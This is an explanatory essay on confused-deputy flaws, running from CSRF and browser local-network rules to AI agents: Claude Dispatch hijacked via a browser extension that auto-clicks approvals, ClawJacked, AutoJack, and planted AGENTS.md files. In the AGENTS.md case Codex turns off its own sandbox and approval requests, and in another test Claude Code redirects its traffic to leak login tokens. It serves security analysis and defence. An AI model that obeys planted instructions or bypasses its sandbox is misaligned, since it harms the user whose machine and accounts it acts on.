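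The header was missing for roughly 3 to 11% of users over HTTP, but for only 0.05 to 0.22% over HTTPS. A proxy can't normally alter encrypted traffic, so the difference suggests that browsers were sending the header and something on the way, such as a company's proxy server, was removing it. Scripts can also ask the browser directly for the referring page's address, and over HTTP they got an answer more often than servers got the header, which supports this explanation. Strict checking was therefore practical on encrypted sites but too expensive on unencrypted ones. Barth (2009) wrote on a W3C mailing list that losing 3% of users would cost a site a significant amount of business.

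Privacy was probably the reason for removing the header. A full web address can reveal what someone searched for, or the name of a confidential project on a company's internal site. Barth and colleagues therefore proposed the Origin header, which gives only the origin of the page that triggered the request, not the full address. In the experiment, proxies and browsers suppressed a trial version of it on just 0.029 to 0.047% of HTTP requests that submitted data.

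One participant in the mailing-list discussion doubted that the proxies would leave the Origin header alone, and Barth answered with these figures. They were weaker evidence than they looked, because nobody had a reason to block the header yet. In April 2008, hardly anyone who ran a proxy had heard of it. Browser makers did adopt it, however.

The Origin check works only if the browser sets the header correctly and the service changes nothing in response to a GET request, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page or an image. The 2008 proposal did not include an Origin header in GET requests. If the accounting service accepted payments by GET, an attacker could use the payment URL as an image address in a forum post, and every reader's browser would request it.

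A site can use the SameSite attribute to mark its session cookie so that the browser withholds it when another site triggers the request. The "strict" setting always withholds the cookie, while "lax" sends it when the user follows an ordinary link. Chrome has treated unmarked cookies as lax since 2020, so step 3 of the walkthrough usually fails there now. Bingler describes the mechanism in the revised cookie standard, which the IETF has approved, according to its *Protocol Action*.

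SameSite cookies leave local services exposed in two ways. Browsers ignore port numbers when deciding whether two addresses belong to the same site, so a page from another program on localhost:3000 can still send a request to localhost:8080 with the cookie attached. And if the accounting service has no login and relies on the address 127.0.0.1 instead, SameSite offers no protection because the browser has no cookie to withhold.

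Each of these repairs gives the request a sign of its source that the attacker's page can't forge. The sign may be a value that only the site's own pages contain, a header that only the browser can write, or a cookie that the browser sends only for the site's own requests. The service can then check which page made the request as well as whose browser sent it. This check is enough as long as the site's own pages act only for the user.

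### How this differs from impersonation and malware

An impersonator uses a stolen password or cookie to connect to a service directly. Better authentication, such as a new password or a code from the user's phone at login, helps against this. It wouldn't stop a forged request, because the attacker relies on the user having logged in properly.

Malware is the attacker's own code running with the user's authority, so the attacker does not need a deputy. Barth and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because malware can replace the browser with a malicious one, which would defeat any check that depends on an honest browser. Hardy calls the Trojan horse, a program that misuses the authority of whoever runs it, the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. A confused deputy is an honest program that a hostile person misdirects with a file name or a web form.

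The argument against checking local requests fails here, as it does for the invoice, because the Tymshare customer could write to BILL only through the compiler.

Barth and colleagues also exclude attacks that run a script inside the honest site's own pages. Such a script can read the secret tokens, and the browser correctly labels its requests as coming from the honest site, so CSRF defenses don't stop it. A case from November 2026 shows how much this can matter when the site is connected to an agent.

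### Claude Dispatch

Dispatch, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent on their computer. The agent can then use the computer's files, applications and connected services, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. The same page warns that a "manipulated instruction" could lead to actions that are difficult or impossible to undo.

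Weizman, who works for the device security company Forever Security, reports in *ThisBash Escape* (4 November 2026) that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. Browser extensions often have permission to run scripts on the sites a user visits. An extension with that permission on claude.ai could send instructions to Claude Desktop as though the user had typed them.

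The attack described in The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) required the user to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the desktop application open. The browser extension could be malicious from the start, or a legitimate one with a security flaw or a compromised update.

In the researchers' test, a script on the claude.ai page opened Dispatch, which the website didn't link to, and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package, but continued after a follow-up message in the user's voice. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the requests appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, and the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. Claude installed the package, whose installation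 script opened the computer's Calculator. A hostile package could have stolen files instead, within the limits of Claude's permissions.

The approval step had the same weakness as the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards each permission request to the user and denies it if nobody answers within ten minutes. The timeout is a sensible precaution for when the user has walked away, but it doesn't help when a script can answer in the user's place. The script could not have clicked an approval button that appeared only in the desktop application or on the user's phone.

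Weizman concedes that an extension with this much access is already a serious compromise, since it can read sensitive pages and act through the user's signed-in sessions. But the extension has no permission to run programs on the computer, whereas Claude Desktop does and used that permission on the extension's behalf. The attack therefore resembles malware inside the page at the website level, but Claude Desktop is a confused deputy at the operating system level.

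The test used a browser and a copy of Claude Desktop on the same machine. The researchers say an extension could also reach Claude Desktop on another computer signed in to the same account, because Dispatch links devices. They didn't demonstrate this, but it is plausible given how Dispatch works. They reported seeing personal Claude accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on customers' work computers. They knew of no real attacks.

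The researchers reported the flaw on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic's reply is known only through them. They say Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. They also say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, The Hacker News found no mention of a retirement on the Dispatch help page. According to the page, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing subscribers "can keep using it for now". Duggan (2026), in *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch*, had seen no further statement from the company by 6 November.

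Weizman also argues that retiring Dispatch won't solve the problem, because two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack. The write-up doesn't include a test of either feature, so this remains a claim about their design. LayerX's work on Claude's separate Chrome extension gives the claim some support. LayerX found that any script running on the trusted site could give Claude commands, no matter who had put the script there.

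### "Signed in" as a stand-in for the user

In some ways, "signed in" is a better stand-in for the user than "local" was. A login distinguishes between two people who share a computer, which the address 127.0.0.1 can't. It also keeps out a page that has used DNS rebinding. Users can sign out, and a service can end a session that looks suspicious.

But a session is evidence that the user signed in earlier. If the user typed a password at nine in the morning, a request made with that session at three in the afternoon may come from the user, a forged form or an extension. Weizman concludes that a signed-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". This was tolerable for websites partly because a session let its holder do only what the site offered. When the site passes instructions to an agent that can run commands, the same session gives access to the user's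 whole account on the computer.

A session can also carry commands from other machines, while a service that trusts only 127.0.0.1 limits its callers to programs on the same machine. In the case Weizman worries about most, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and an extension in the browser at home sends commands to the laptop. Accepting only local commands would be safer in that case because it would block the home computer.

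Requiring a login changes very little in the invoice example. The user asked the agent to pay, so they would willingly sign it in to the accounting service. The agent isn't a web page, so its request would have no Origin header from attacker.example for the service to reject. The service would receive the request to pay the stranger's account in a valid session, from a program the user had authorised to make payments.

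## The dispute over whether web pages may contact the local machine

A local service can reject a forged request if its developer added the right check. Many developers haven't, so browser makers have long argued about the more drastic remedy of stopping pages on the public internet from contacting the user's machine at all. Chrome, Edge and Firefox now ask the user before allowing such contact. Safari doesn't ask, and Apple's engineers have reasons for disliking permission prompts of this kind.

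### What the same-origin policy leaves open

As in the forged payment, a page on attacker.example can send a form or another simple request to localhost:8080, although it can't read the reply. Before sending other kinds of requests, such as one with an unusual header, the browser sends a preliminary request called a preflight, and continues only if the server's reply allows that page's origin. Preflights are part of cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a server specify which other origins may read its replies.

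Materialize's *Function validate_origin*, part of the documentation for a database with an MCP server, warns that the server's CORS layer controls only the headers on replies. The server may already have acted on a request by the time the browser reads those headers, so it also has to check the Origin header on each incoming request. Developers sometimes assume that a CORS setting blocks unwanted requests by itself.

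WebSockets give a page more access than ordinary HTTP requests do, because the same-origin policy doesn't restrict them. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that a page and a server can send each other messages at any time. A page on attacker.example can open one to localhost:8080 and, if the service accepts, read everything the service sends back without DNS rebinding. The connection begins as an HTTP request and then switches to its own protocol. The browser puts the page's origin in that request, where scripts can't change it, but leaves the service to decide whether to accept the connection.

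A server that checks a request's origin has to match it exactly. PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, accepted any origin that began with "http://localhost". According to DevGuard's *GHSA-wj6g-v78p-6fx3* (2026), this let a page on localhost.evil.example call the tools of a server that a user had started with the default settings. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis on browsers' new local-network rules, describes a similar mistake in ASUS driver software, which accepted any origin that contained the company's host name.

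A service must also decide what to do when a request has no Origin header. The official TypeScript kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accepts such requests because, according to the MCP documentation, clients other than browsers don't send the header. That is sensible for a check meant to keep out hostile web pages, but any program other than a browser can pass it.

### Apple, Arduino and the loopback address

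The browser makers' disagreement is clearest in a request that Mohanathas (2017) filed with WebKit, the engine inside Safari. Browsers block mixed content, which is unencrypted material on an encrypted page, because someone on the network could have altered it. Traffic to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, never reaches a network, so Mohanathas asked for an exemption that would let an https page in Safari fetch data from http://127.0.0.1, as Chrome already did.

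Alexey Proskuryakov, an Apple engineer, replied the same day that WebKit should consider blocking such access completely. Any page could exploit bugs in a local service or extract data from it that was intended only for other programs on the machine. Proskuryakov later added that web pages were "incredibly unlikely" to have a legitimate reason to contact localhost.

Over the next nine years, developers gave many reasons for letting web pages contact the local machine. Arduino makes small programmable circuit boards. People write code for them on its website, and a local program passes the code to the board. Luca Cipriani of Arduino wrote in 2018 that the program was on a couple of hundred thousand devices. Zotero, which manages references for academics, wanted its Microsoft Word add-in to reach the library on the user's computer. Its developers said the alternative was slower and would require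 people to upload their research libraries.

Safari's block also pushed developers into risky workarounds. Arduino created a certificate authority on each user's machine and made the computer trust it, so that the local program could use https. A certificate authority certifies websites' identities, so anyone who stole its key could impersonate any site to that user. Arduino deleted the key afterwards, but users have to trust every company that uses this workaround to be as careful.

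Proskuryakov preferred the certificate to open access, partly because the trouble of installing it would discourage people. But as Cipriani pointed out, Safari still let unencrypted pages contact the loopback. This weakened Proskuryakov's argument, because an attacker could serve the hostile page over http. The rule mostly hindered honest sites that used encryption.

By 2021 both sides wanted only encrypted pages to be able to contact the loopback. Titouan Rigoudy, who was working on the restriction for Chrome, asked WebKit to allow encrypted pages first, so that developers would have an alternative to move to. John Wilander of Apple refused to do that without blocking unencrypted pages at the same time. He expected browser makers to allow encrypted pages quickly and then take years to block unencrypted ones, which is roughly what happened at Google.

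### Why Private Network Access stalled

Google first tried to restrict this access with a proposal called Private Network Access. A public page could contact a private address only if the page had loaded over HTTPS and the device at that address allowed requests from public sites. The browser would check for this permission by sending a preflight request with a special header, and Chrome required a matching header in the response.

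Chrome 94 began blocking requests from unencrypted public pages in September 2021, but let sites sign up for a temporary exemption. The preflights came a few versions later, but in March 2022 Chrome announced it was rolling them back after problems in version 98. Chrome's *Private Network Access update* records that the team extended the exemption in December 2022 and again in March 2023.

Old hardware was a large part of the trouble. A printer that stopped receiving updates years ago can't answer a preflight introduced since then. Luo explains in *Private Network Access Permission prompt origin trial* that the https requirement also caused problems for sites that controlled household devices. Such a site had to move to https to keep its access, but the rule against mixed content then blocked its requests to the device, which understood only http. The device usually couldn't switch to https,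 because many local devices have no way to get a certificate that browsers accept.

The preflight also had a weakness that newer printers would not have fixed. It left the decision to the local program, whose developer may have different interests from the user's. In June 2025 researchers disclosed that Android apps from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been listening on the phone's loopback interface. Tracking scripts on ordinary websites sent identifiers to the apps, which let the companies link people's browsing to a persistent advertising identity, even in private browsing mode. As van Ieperen points out, Private Network Access would not have prevented this, since an app designed to collect the data can approve the request.

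### Local Network Access asks the user

Days after that disclosure, Chrome (2025) announced a replacement called Local Network Access, in which the user decides. WICG's *Local Network Access*, the draft specification, sorts addresses into three groups. Loopback addresses refer to the same machine, local addresses have meaning only on the current network, and all others are public. The browser records which group a page came from. When a public page tries to reach a local or loopback address, the browser checks that the page arrived securely and then asks the user whether to allow the connection. If the user agrees, the browser also relaxes the rule against mixed content for many such requests, which solves the problem Luo described for those requests.

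The browser checks the IP address it has actually connected to and repeats the check for each new connection, so changing the address a domain name points to, known as DNS rebinding, no longer helps an attacker much. A page that uses rebinding against an unencrypted local service must normally be loaded over HTTP, and Chromium silently rejects local requests from HTTP pages.

Browser makers introduced the restriction in stages, and WebSockets came later than ordinary requests:

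| Browser | Ordinary requests from public pages to the loopback | WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Asks the user since version 142 (October 2025) | Asks since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | Asks since version 143 | Not covered at first; follows Chromium's later change |
| Firefox | Asks by default since version 153 (July 2026) | Asks since version 154 (August 2026) |
| Safari | No such permission; blocks plain http requests from https pages as mixed content | No such permission; blocks unencrypted connections from https pages |

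The Chrome dates come from Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets*, a guide for customers whose network tests the change affected. It also says that other Chromium-based browsers enforce the WebSocket rule. The starting version for Edge comes from Microsoft. Mozilla first announced the restriction for all Firefox users in the notes for version 150 in April 2026, but LWN's *Firefox 150 released* (2026) reports that Mozilla seemed to have removed the entry a day later. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced it again for version 153. MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) give 18 August as the release date for version 154, which extended the restriction to WebSockets.

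Apple's plans are less clear. Gower (2025) added interface definitions for the feature to WebKit in *Add Local Network Access IDL files*, and van Ieperen reports that Apple intends to support the standard. But a developer wrote in Chromium's February 2026 *Intent to Ship* discussion that, apart from some comments on permission names, "We have heard nothing from webkit." In August 2026 Gunes Acar, who supervised van Ieperen's thesis, asked in the Mohanathas thread whether Apple was working on an alternative, since Safari was by then the only major browser without the protection.

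Wilander had already explained Apple's reluctance there in June 2025, calling it a "last resort" to ask users, because most people can't judge what a connection to their own machine might do. Wilander preferred to limit the access itself. One version, which Wilander called "latch mode", would let a page contact one port and then block all the others. A company's sign-in page could then reach the sign-in program but not the accounting service. The WICG draft, by contrast, allows a browser to let a site with permission contact every local service on the machine.

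### How often the question comes up, and for what

Van Ieperen's thesis offers some evidence about whether people will be able to answer sensibly. Nine servers in New York visited the 45,000 most popular websites on a list from December 2025 with an automated copy of Chrome and recorded all network traffic. The direct requests to local addresses, including 520 to 127.0.0.1, came from a few dozen sites, so most people will seldom see the question.

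When a browser asks whether to allow a site's local requests, the right answer will often be unclear. Scripts on the sites of the engineers' association IEEE, the Russian bank Sberbank and several phone companies probed visitors' machines for signs of automated browsing. Other requests were mistakes, such as the 54 that a Colombian government site made for images at an address that only worked on its own internal network. Most of the rest came from sites trying to communicate with a program on the computer, such as a sign-in tool. A site can check whether it already has permission and, if not, explain why the prompt is about to appear, but none of the 45,000 sites made that check. Van Ieperen worries that people will learn to click "Allow" on everything.

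Atlassian's *Chrome Local Network Access blocking Forge app frontend fetch requests* describes apps inside its products that stopped working because Chrome blocked their requests without first asking users for permission. A security product from Jamf, which sells tools for managing company computers, gave remote company resources addresses from a range reserved for private networks. Chrome therefore treated those resources as local devices and warned employees about their employer's cloud services.

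These drawbacks seem acceptable. A person who refuses an unexplained prompt will usually lose nothing, while before the change a hostile page could try every service on the machine unnoticed. Still, the protection has gaps that affect the accounting service. Chromium applies the restriction to frames inside a page but not to the page in the main window, so an attacker's form can still send the whole tab to http://localhost:8080/pay. If the service relies only on the address 127.0.0.1, it would already have paid by the time the user saw the tab change.

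Pages from the local network are also exempt for now. WICG gives the example of a sign-in page on a public wireless network, which could send the user to a malicious page that attacks services on the user's laptop.

Van Ieperen found another way around the check. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message contains the name of the site it is connecting to. An attacker can point all subdomains of a domain they own to 127.0.0.1 and put an identifier in the subdomain. Chrome 144 sent this message before deciding whether to prompt the user for permission, and if the encrypted connection then failed, it never showed the prompt. A test version of Firefox showed the prompt but let the message through even when the user refused. This method can send a short text one way to a program that is listening for it, which is enough for tracking but not for making an ordinary accounting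 service pay someone.

WICG tells the makers of local services that they should not consider themselves "absolved of responsibility", and that a router, for instance, must defend itself against forged requests whatever the browser does. The draft also infers trust from location fairly directly. It requires no permission for requests that originate from the loopback, because software on the user's device already has "the most privileged vantage point" on the user's network. The software does have that position, but an agent in the same position may be following instructions from someone other than the user.

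### MCP Inspector

The first of three cases involving agent software did not require an agent to be running. It involved MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test MCP servers. The tool has a page that opens in the browser and a proxy that can start programs on the computer and pass messages to them, as an agent does with a local MCP server.

According to Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), the proxy required no authentication and accepted requests from any origin. The request named the program to start, so a website could run any command on the computer of a visitor who had the tool open. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

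Browsers treated the address 0.0.0.0 as another name for the local machine, which helped attackers get past the early restrictions. Van Ieperen confirms that Local Network Access now covers this address. Docker puts much of the blame on this browser behavior, but it overstates the address's importance when it says that the address let pages bypass the same-origin policy. The policy had never forbidden pages to send this kind of request, and an attacker who can run commands doesn't need to read the reply, because the command can send out the stolen data.

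Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw by making the proxy require a secret session token and check where requests came from. The developers had treated the proxy as an internal part of their tool that only the page would use, but because it listened on the loopback interface, every other page in the user's browser could also send it requests.

### ClawJacked

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. People connect it to their messages, files and accounts. A local program called the gateway coordinates all this and takes commands over a WebSocket. Unlike MCP Inspector's proxy, the gateway required a password or token, limited how often anyone could guess it, and required the user to approve each new device before it could pair with the agent.

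In February 2026, Oasis Security disclosed an attack it called ClawJacked, which let a website take control of an AI agent through the agent's local gateway. A script on any website the user visited could open a WebSocket to the gateway and guess passwords. The gateway did not limit guesses over loopback connections, and in the company's tests the script could make hundreds per second. Once it had guessed a weak password, the script could register as a trusted device and give the agent orders, because the gateway approved new devices on the loopback without asking the user.

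Both exemptions rest on the assumption that a loopback connection means the user is at the keyboard. If that were true, they would be reasonable, because somebody who mistypes their own password shouldn't get locked out, and a person who installs a companion app on the same computer has, in a sense, already approved it. Together, though, the exemptions removed two good defences. OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within about a day. It checked the origin of browser connections, limited password guesses from browsers on the loopback too, and stopped pairing those browsers silently.

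The attack also came before Chrome began asking users about WebSocket connections to the loopback address in April. Chrome was already asking about ordinary requests to that address in February.

### AutoJack and a missing link

In the third case, an agent did the browsing. Microsoft researchers found that AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool, was vulnerable to an attack they call AutoJack. They built a small agent that summarises web pages, ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a hostile page. The agent opened the page in an automated browser. A script on the page opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio on port 8081, and AutoGen Studio started the Windows Calculator under the developer's account.

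Microsoft lists three errors. The first concerns the Origin header. The second is that the login check skipped every address used for MCP, because the designers expected the code behind those addresses to do its own check. Nobody wrote that check, so turning on logins protected the rest of AutoGen Studio but left those addresses open. The third is that AutoGen Studio took the name of the program to run from the web address of the connection, an error similar to the one in MCP Inspector.

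The second and third errors would be enough for the attack if the service accepted the connection. The first error is supposed to explain why it did, but the explanation is hard to follow. AutoGen Studio permitted only two origins, http://127.0.0.1 and http://localhost. Microsoft writes that this list would block a hostile site opened in a person's browser tab, since the browser would send that site's name as the Origin. It then says the list doesn't block the same page in the agent's browser, because anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity".

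Whether a person or a program controls it, a browser takes the Origin from the address of the page, so a script from attacker.example carries the origin attacker.example. Microsoft's post states in one sentence that the origin of a script is whatever site the agent navigated to and that the resulting connection satisfies the list. These claims can't both be true of a page on a hostile site. The connection does come from the loopback address, but so would a connection from the user's own browser. The Hacker News repeats the explanation without resolving the contradiction.

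Probably nothing compared the Origin with the list when a WebSocket opened. The post calls the error "missing" origin validation, and the connection-handling code it quotes contains no such comparison. AutoGen Studio is built on FastAPI, a common web framework whose standard CORS component does not check WebSocket connections. If the list was a setting for that component, it would have looked like a defence but had no effect on this connection. Neither of the two fixes Microsoft describes changes the list, which is consistent with this explanation.

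Some agents could also get past a working Origin check by using something other than a browser. Microsoft mentions tools that run code or fetch pages directly, and such tools can send any Origin header, or none. This doesn't explain the demonstration, though, because it used a browser.

The difference affects what AutoJack shows about agents. If the list had no effect, an ordinary browser tab could also have carried out the attack, at least before browsers began asking for permission to open local WebSocket connections. The agent would still have made the attack easier, because the attacker could plant a link in something the agent reads instead of luring the developer to a page. But AutoJack would then be another case of a service that failed to check the Origin, not evidence that an agent's browser defeats the check. Opening the demonstration page in an ordinary tab, against the vulnerable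 version, would settle the question, but Microsoft doesn't report having tried this.

The fix to AutoGen Studio is better than the diagnosis of the flaw. The server now receives the program to run in a separate HTTP request and stores it under a session identifier. The WebSocket accepts only an identifier that the server has already stored, and the MCP addresses go through the normal login check. A commit list on Morph dates the change to 11 March 2026, three months before Microsoft described the attack.

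Accounts also differ on who was exposed. Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software, and that it checked this by inspecting version 0.4.2.2. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. Microsoft's statement therefore holds for the stable version, which PyPI users get by default. Anyone who had installed either pre-release was exposed, and at the time of The Hacker News's report, PyPI had no repaired version for them to move to.

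### What the Origin header establishes when an agent is browsing

If AutoGen Studio had actually compared the Origin header with its list, it would probably have blocked the hostile page in the agent's browser as well as in the developer's. The header identifies the site whose page made the request, so an Origin check works even when an agent is browsing instead of the user, provided the agent's browser reports the Origin accurately.

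Services could treat a request from their own page as the user's wish because a person who fills in a form has usually decided to do so. An agent may instead be acting on text written by a stranger. Suppose the accounting service has its own payment page, and the agent opens it to pay the invoice, enters the bank details from the PDF and presses the button. The browser correctly reports the origin as http://localhost:8080, and the service accepts the payment because the request came from its own page.

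The permission prompt has the same problem, because it relies on a person looking at the browser and knowing why the page is trying to connect. An agent's browser may run without a visible window, and if the agent can press "Allow", a hostile page can include text meant to make it do so.

In the original example, the agent calls the accounting service through a tool, without an Origin header, and a service that follows the MCP kit's practice accepts such requests. Rejecting them would block every legitimate program that isn't a browser, but would do little to stop a browser or a program that can copy the header. The bank details would also still be wrong if the request carried an accepted origin.

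## Local files taken as trusted code or instructions

The user saved the invoice to the Downloads folder, but a website can also save a file there without being asked. A program that checks only the folder can't tell whether the user or a website saved the file. Premise 2 of the local-trust inference, applied to the disk, treats a file's location as evidence that the user put it there. Early versions of Java relied on that evidence, and coding agents rely on it today when they look for instructions in the folder where they start.

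### Java's trust in the local disk

A Java program is made of pieces called classes, and Java loads a class when another class first refers to it. According to Securing Java's *Slash and Burn*, Java looked for each class on the local disk and requested it from the applet's web server only if it wasn't there. Early versions gave classes from the disk extra privileges because the browser's own classes were stored there. In version 1.0 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), built-in classes from the disk could also skip the verification required for all other code, McGraw and Felten explain elsewhere in Securing Java.

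An attacker therefore had to get a hostile class onto the disk and make Java load it. Getting it onto the disk was easy because browsers cache recently viewed files. Making Java load it was harder. Java turned the dots in a class name into slashes to get a file path, so security.book.chapter5 became security\book\chapter5. A path without a leading slash led only to files below the current folder.

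In March 1996 David Hopwood, at Oxford University, found that Java 1.0.1 and Netscape Navigator 2.01 wrongly accepted class names that began with a slash. Such a name could point to any file on the disk. The attack worked like this:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, and the browser runs the applet on it.
2. The applet fetches another file from the attacker's server as if it were an image or a sound. The file is really a Java class. The browser saves a copy in its cache.
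3. The attacker knows how the browser organises its cache, and so can work out that the copy is at, say, \programs\browser\cache\file407.
4. The applet mentions a class called \programs.browser.cache.file407. Java converts the name into that path, finds the file, and loads it as trusted code because it came from the local disk.
5. The class can now do anything to the machine that the browser's own code could do, including reading the user's files.

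The file was on the local disk, so premise 1 was true, but premise 2 was false because the browser had put the file there at a stranger's request during ordinary caching.

Hopwood (1996), in *Java security bug (applets can load native methods)*, warned that the flaw affected every version of Java based on Sun's source code, and withheld the details until Sun and Netscape had released patches. Netscape's patch, in Navigator 2.02, rejected class names that began with a slash. This stopped the attack but would not have prevented another way of getting Java to load a cached file.

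In JDK 1.0.2, Sun stopped treating code as trusted just because it came from the disk. McGraw and Felten write that this happened "behind the scenes with little fanfare", though one sentence in their account dates the change to JDK 1.1. JDK 1.2, whose design Gong described in *Java Security Architecture (JDK1.2)* (1998), extended security checks beyond applets to applications. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* states that there is "no longer a built-in concept that all local code is trusted".

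An applet's location still affected what it could do. In February 1997, Ben Laurie and a researcher who used the name Major Malfunction got Internet Explorer to run an applet from its cache, as McGraw and Felten recount in Securing Java's *Cache Cramming*. Laurie and Major Malfunction claimed that Java relaxed its rules for cached code. McGraw and Felten reply that Java had stopped doing so in JDK 1.0.2, unless the cache was in a folder where Java was set to look for classes. But Java still let every applet connect to the machine it came from, the rule behind the fix for the 1996 network flaw. An applet loaded from the user's cache had come from the user's machine, so it could test which local services were listening. Microsoft released a patch.

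### Local web pages and marked downloads

Browsers had a similar problem with web pages saved to disk. A page's origin normally includes its host name, but a local file has none. If the browser puts all local files in one origin, the same-origin policy lets a script in any saved page read every other file the user can read. The script can then send the contents to a stranger. In his 2011 standard on web origins, Barth noted that browsers had historically given local files a great deal of privilege, and called a separate origin for each file the most secure option.

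Chrome gives each local file its own origin. For years Firefox compromised by letting a local page read files in its own folder and subfolders. One hostile page in the Downloads folder could therefore read the user's other downloads if the attacker guessed their names. On Android, researchers showed that a web page sent as an attachment through a popular messaging app could read attachments from the victim's other contacts, because the app stored them together under predictable names. Since version 68, released in 2019, Firefox has also given each local file its own origin.

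Operating systems took a different approach and recorded where files came from. Since 2004, browsers and mail programs on Windows have attached a label called the Mark of the Web to files they save from the internet. macOS has had a similar "quarantine" label since 2007. When the user first opens a marked program, Windows may check its reputation, and macOS checks who signed it and whether Apple has scanned it. Either system can warn the user or refuse to run the program. With this crude form of provenance, the system no longer assumes that the user chose a program just because it is on the disk, which directly corrects premise 2.

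The labels depend on the program that saves the file. Git, which developers use to copy software projects, doesn't normally add them, and some programs for unpacking archives have dropped them. Many USB sticks also use a format that can't store them.

Plain text escaped for another reason. Browsers generally label text files too, but the operating system checks the label when somebody opens or runs a file, not each time a program reads one. Until recently this was sensible, because a text editor only displays what it reads. Chromium relies on the same assumption when it distinguishes downloading a file from running it. Microsoft Office was an early exception because its documents can contain small programs, so Office itself checks the label and opens labeled documents in a restricted, read-only view. Coding agents also read documents that can make them act.

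### The AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a plain-text file in which developers give coding agents instructions for a project, such as how to run its tests. It began with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the tools that adopted it voluntarily. An agent reads the file automatically and follows it much as it would follow the user.

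On 22 October 2026, Weizman and Samet reported in Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* that the company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing the malicious package function-color on a customer's machine. They traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

The researchers showed one possible route with a page that saves a file called AGENTS.md to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a download notification, and Brave asked first. A website could therefore have planted the customer's file, though the test doesn't show that one did.

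The researchers then ran the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task. The file is about 13 kilobytes long and reads like dull engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. Its length and tone matter because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

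Codex follows the file and adds a new tool server to its own settings. The command meant to start this server installs function-color instead. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex starts a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval requests turned off. David writes that the file told Codex to do this, whereas KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever as calling the override "a flag the model wrote itself". Both could be true if the model wrote the command because the file told it to. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, later Codex sessions run the attacker's command in any project.

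The command ran in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package, function-color, once. It is unclear how much harm function-color would have done on a Mac. The attacker's command used a Mac tool to start the installation, but David describes the package's wider campaign as delivering malware to Windows systems.

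Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers tested it with a CLAUDE.md, its equivalent file, that they wrote themselves; they never found one like it on a customer's machine. It contained an instruction to send requests through the company's internal gateway, which was actually the researchers' server. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to access Anthropic's real service as the user. In the next session, their server could also answer in place of the model and send back commands to run. Claude Code changed the setting to redirect its requests in about half the attempts. It normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones. The researchers got commands to run within the same session about a fifth of the time.

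Forever also published data from its customers' machines showing that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder and roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Its summary doesn't give the number of customers or sessions behind these shares. "Customers" seems to mean companies, so a large firm would count if a single employee had once started an agent in Downloads. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that customers started more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there, but without the total number of sessions, this doesn't show how common the habit is.

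Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this attack. KIberblick calls the post partly an advertisement and notes that nobody has independently checked the figures, so the percentages deserve some caution. The basic mechanism is easier to believe because the agents' makers document how the agents look for these files.

The documentation suggests that Claude Code users may be exposed even if they don't start it directly in Downloads. According to KIberblick, since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md from the folder where it starts and every folder above it, wherever there is no CLAUDE.md. Someone who unpacks a project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder may therefore also load a planted file from Downloads.

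As of 2 November, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) had found no public response from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies advise starting agents in a project's own folder. Weizman and Samet argue that neither company has anything to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page.

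That excuses the companies too easily. Browser makers warn people about known phishing pages even though displaying pages is a browser's job. An agent's maker could have the agent check the download label before following an instruction file, as Office does with documents, or refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder. It could also stop instruction files from changing the agent's own settings without the user's approval. Both of Forever's attacks needed such a change. None of these measures would catch every hostile file, but each would have made the customer's file less dangerous.

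### How the two attacks compare

The 1996 and 2026 attacks follow a similar path from a web page to the user's authority:

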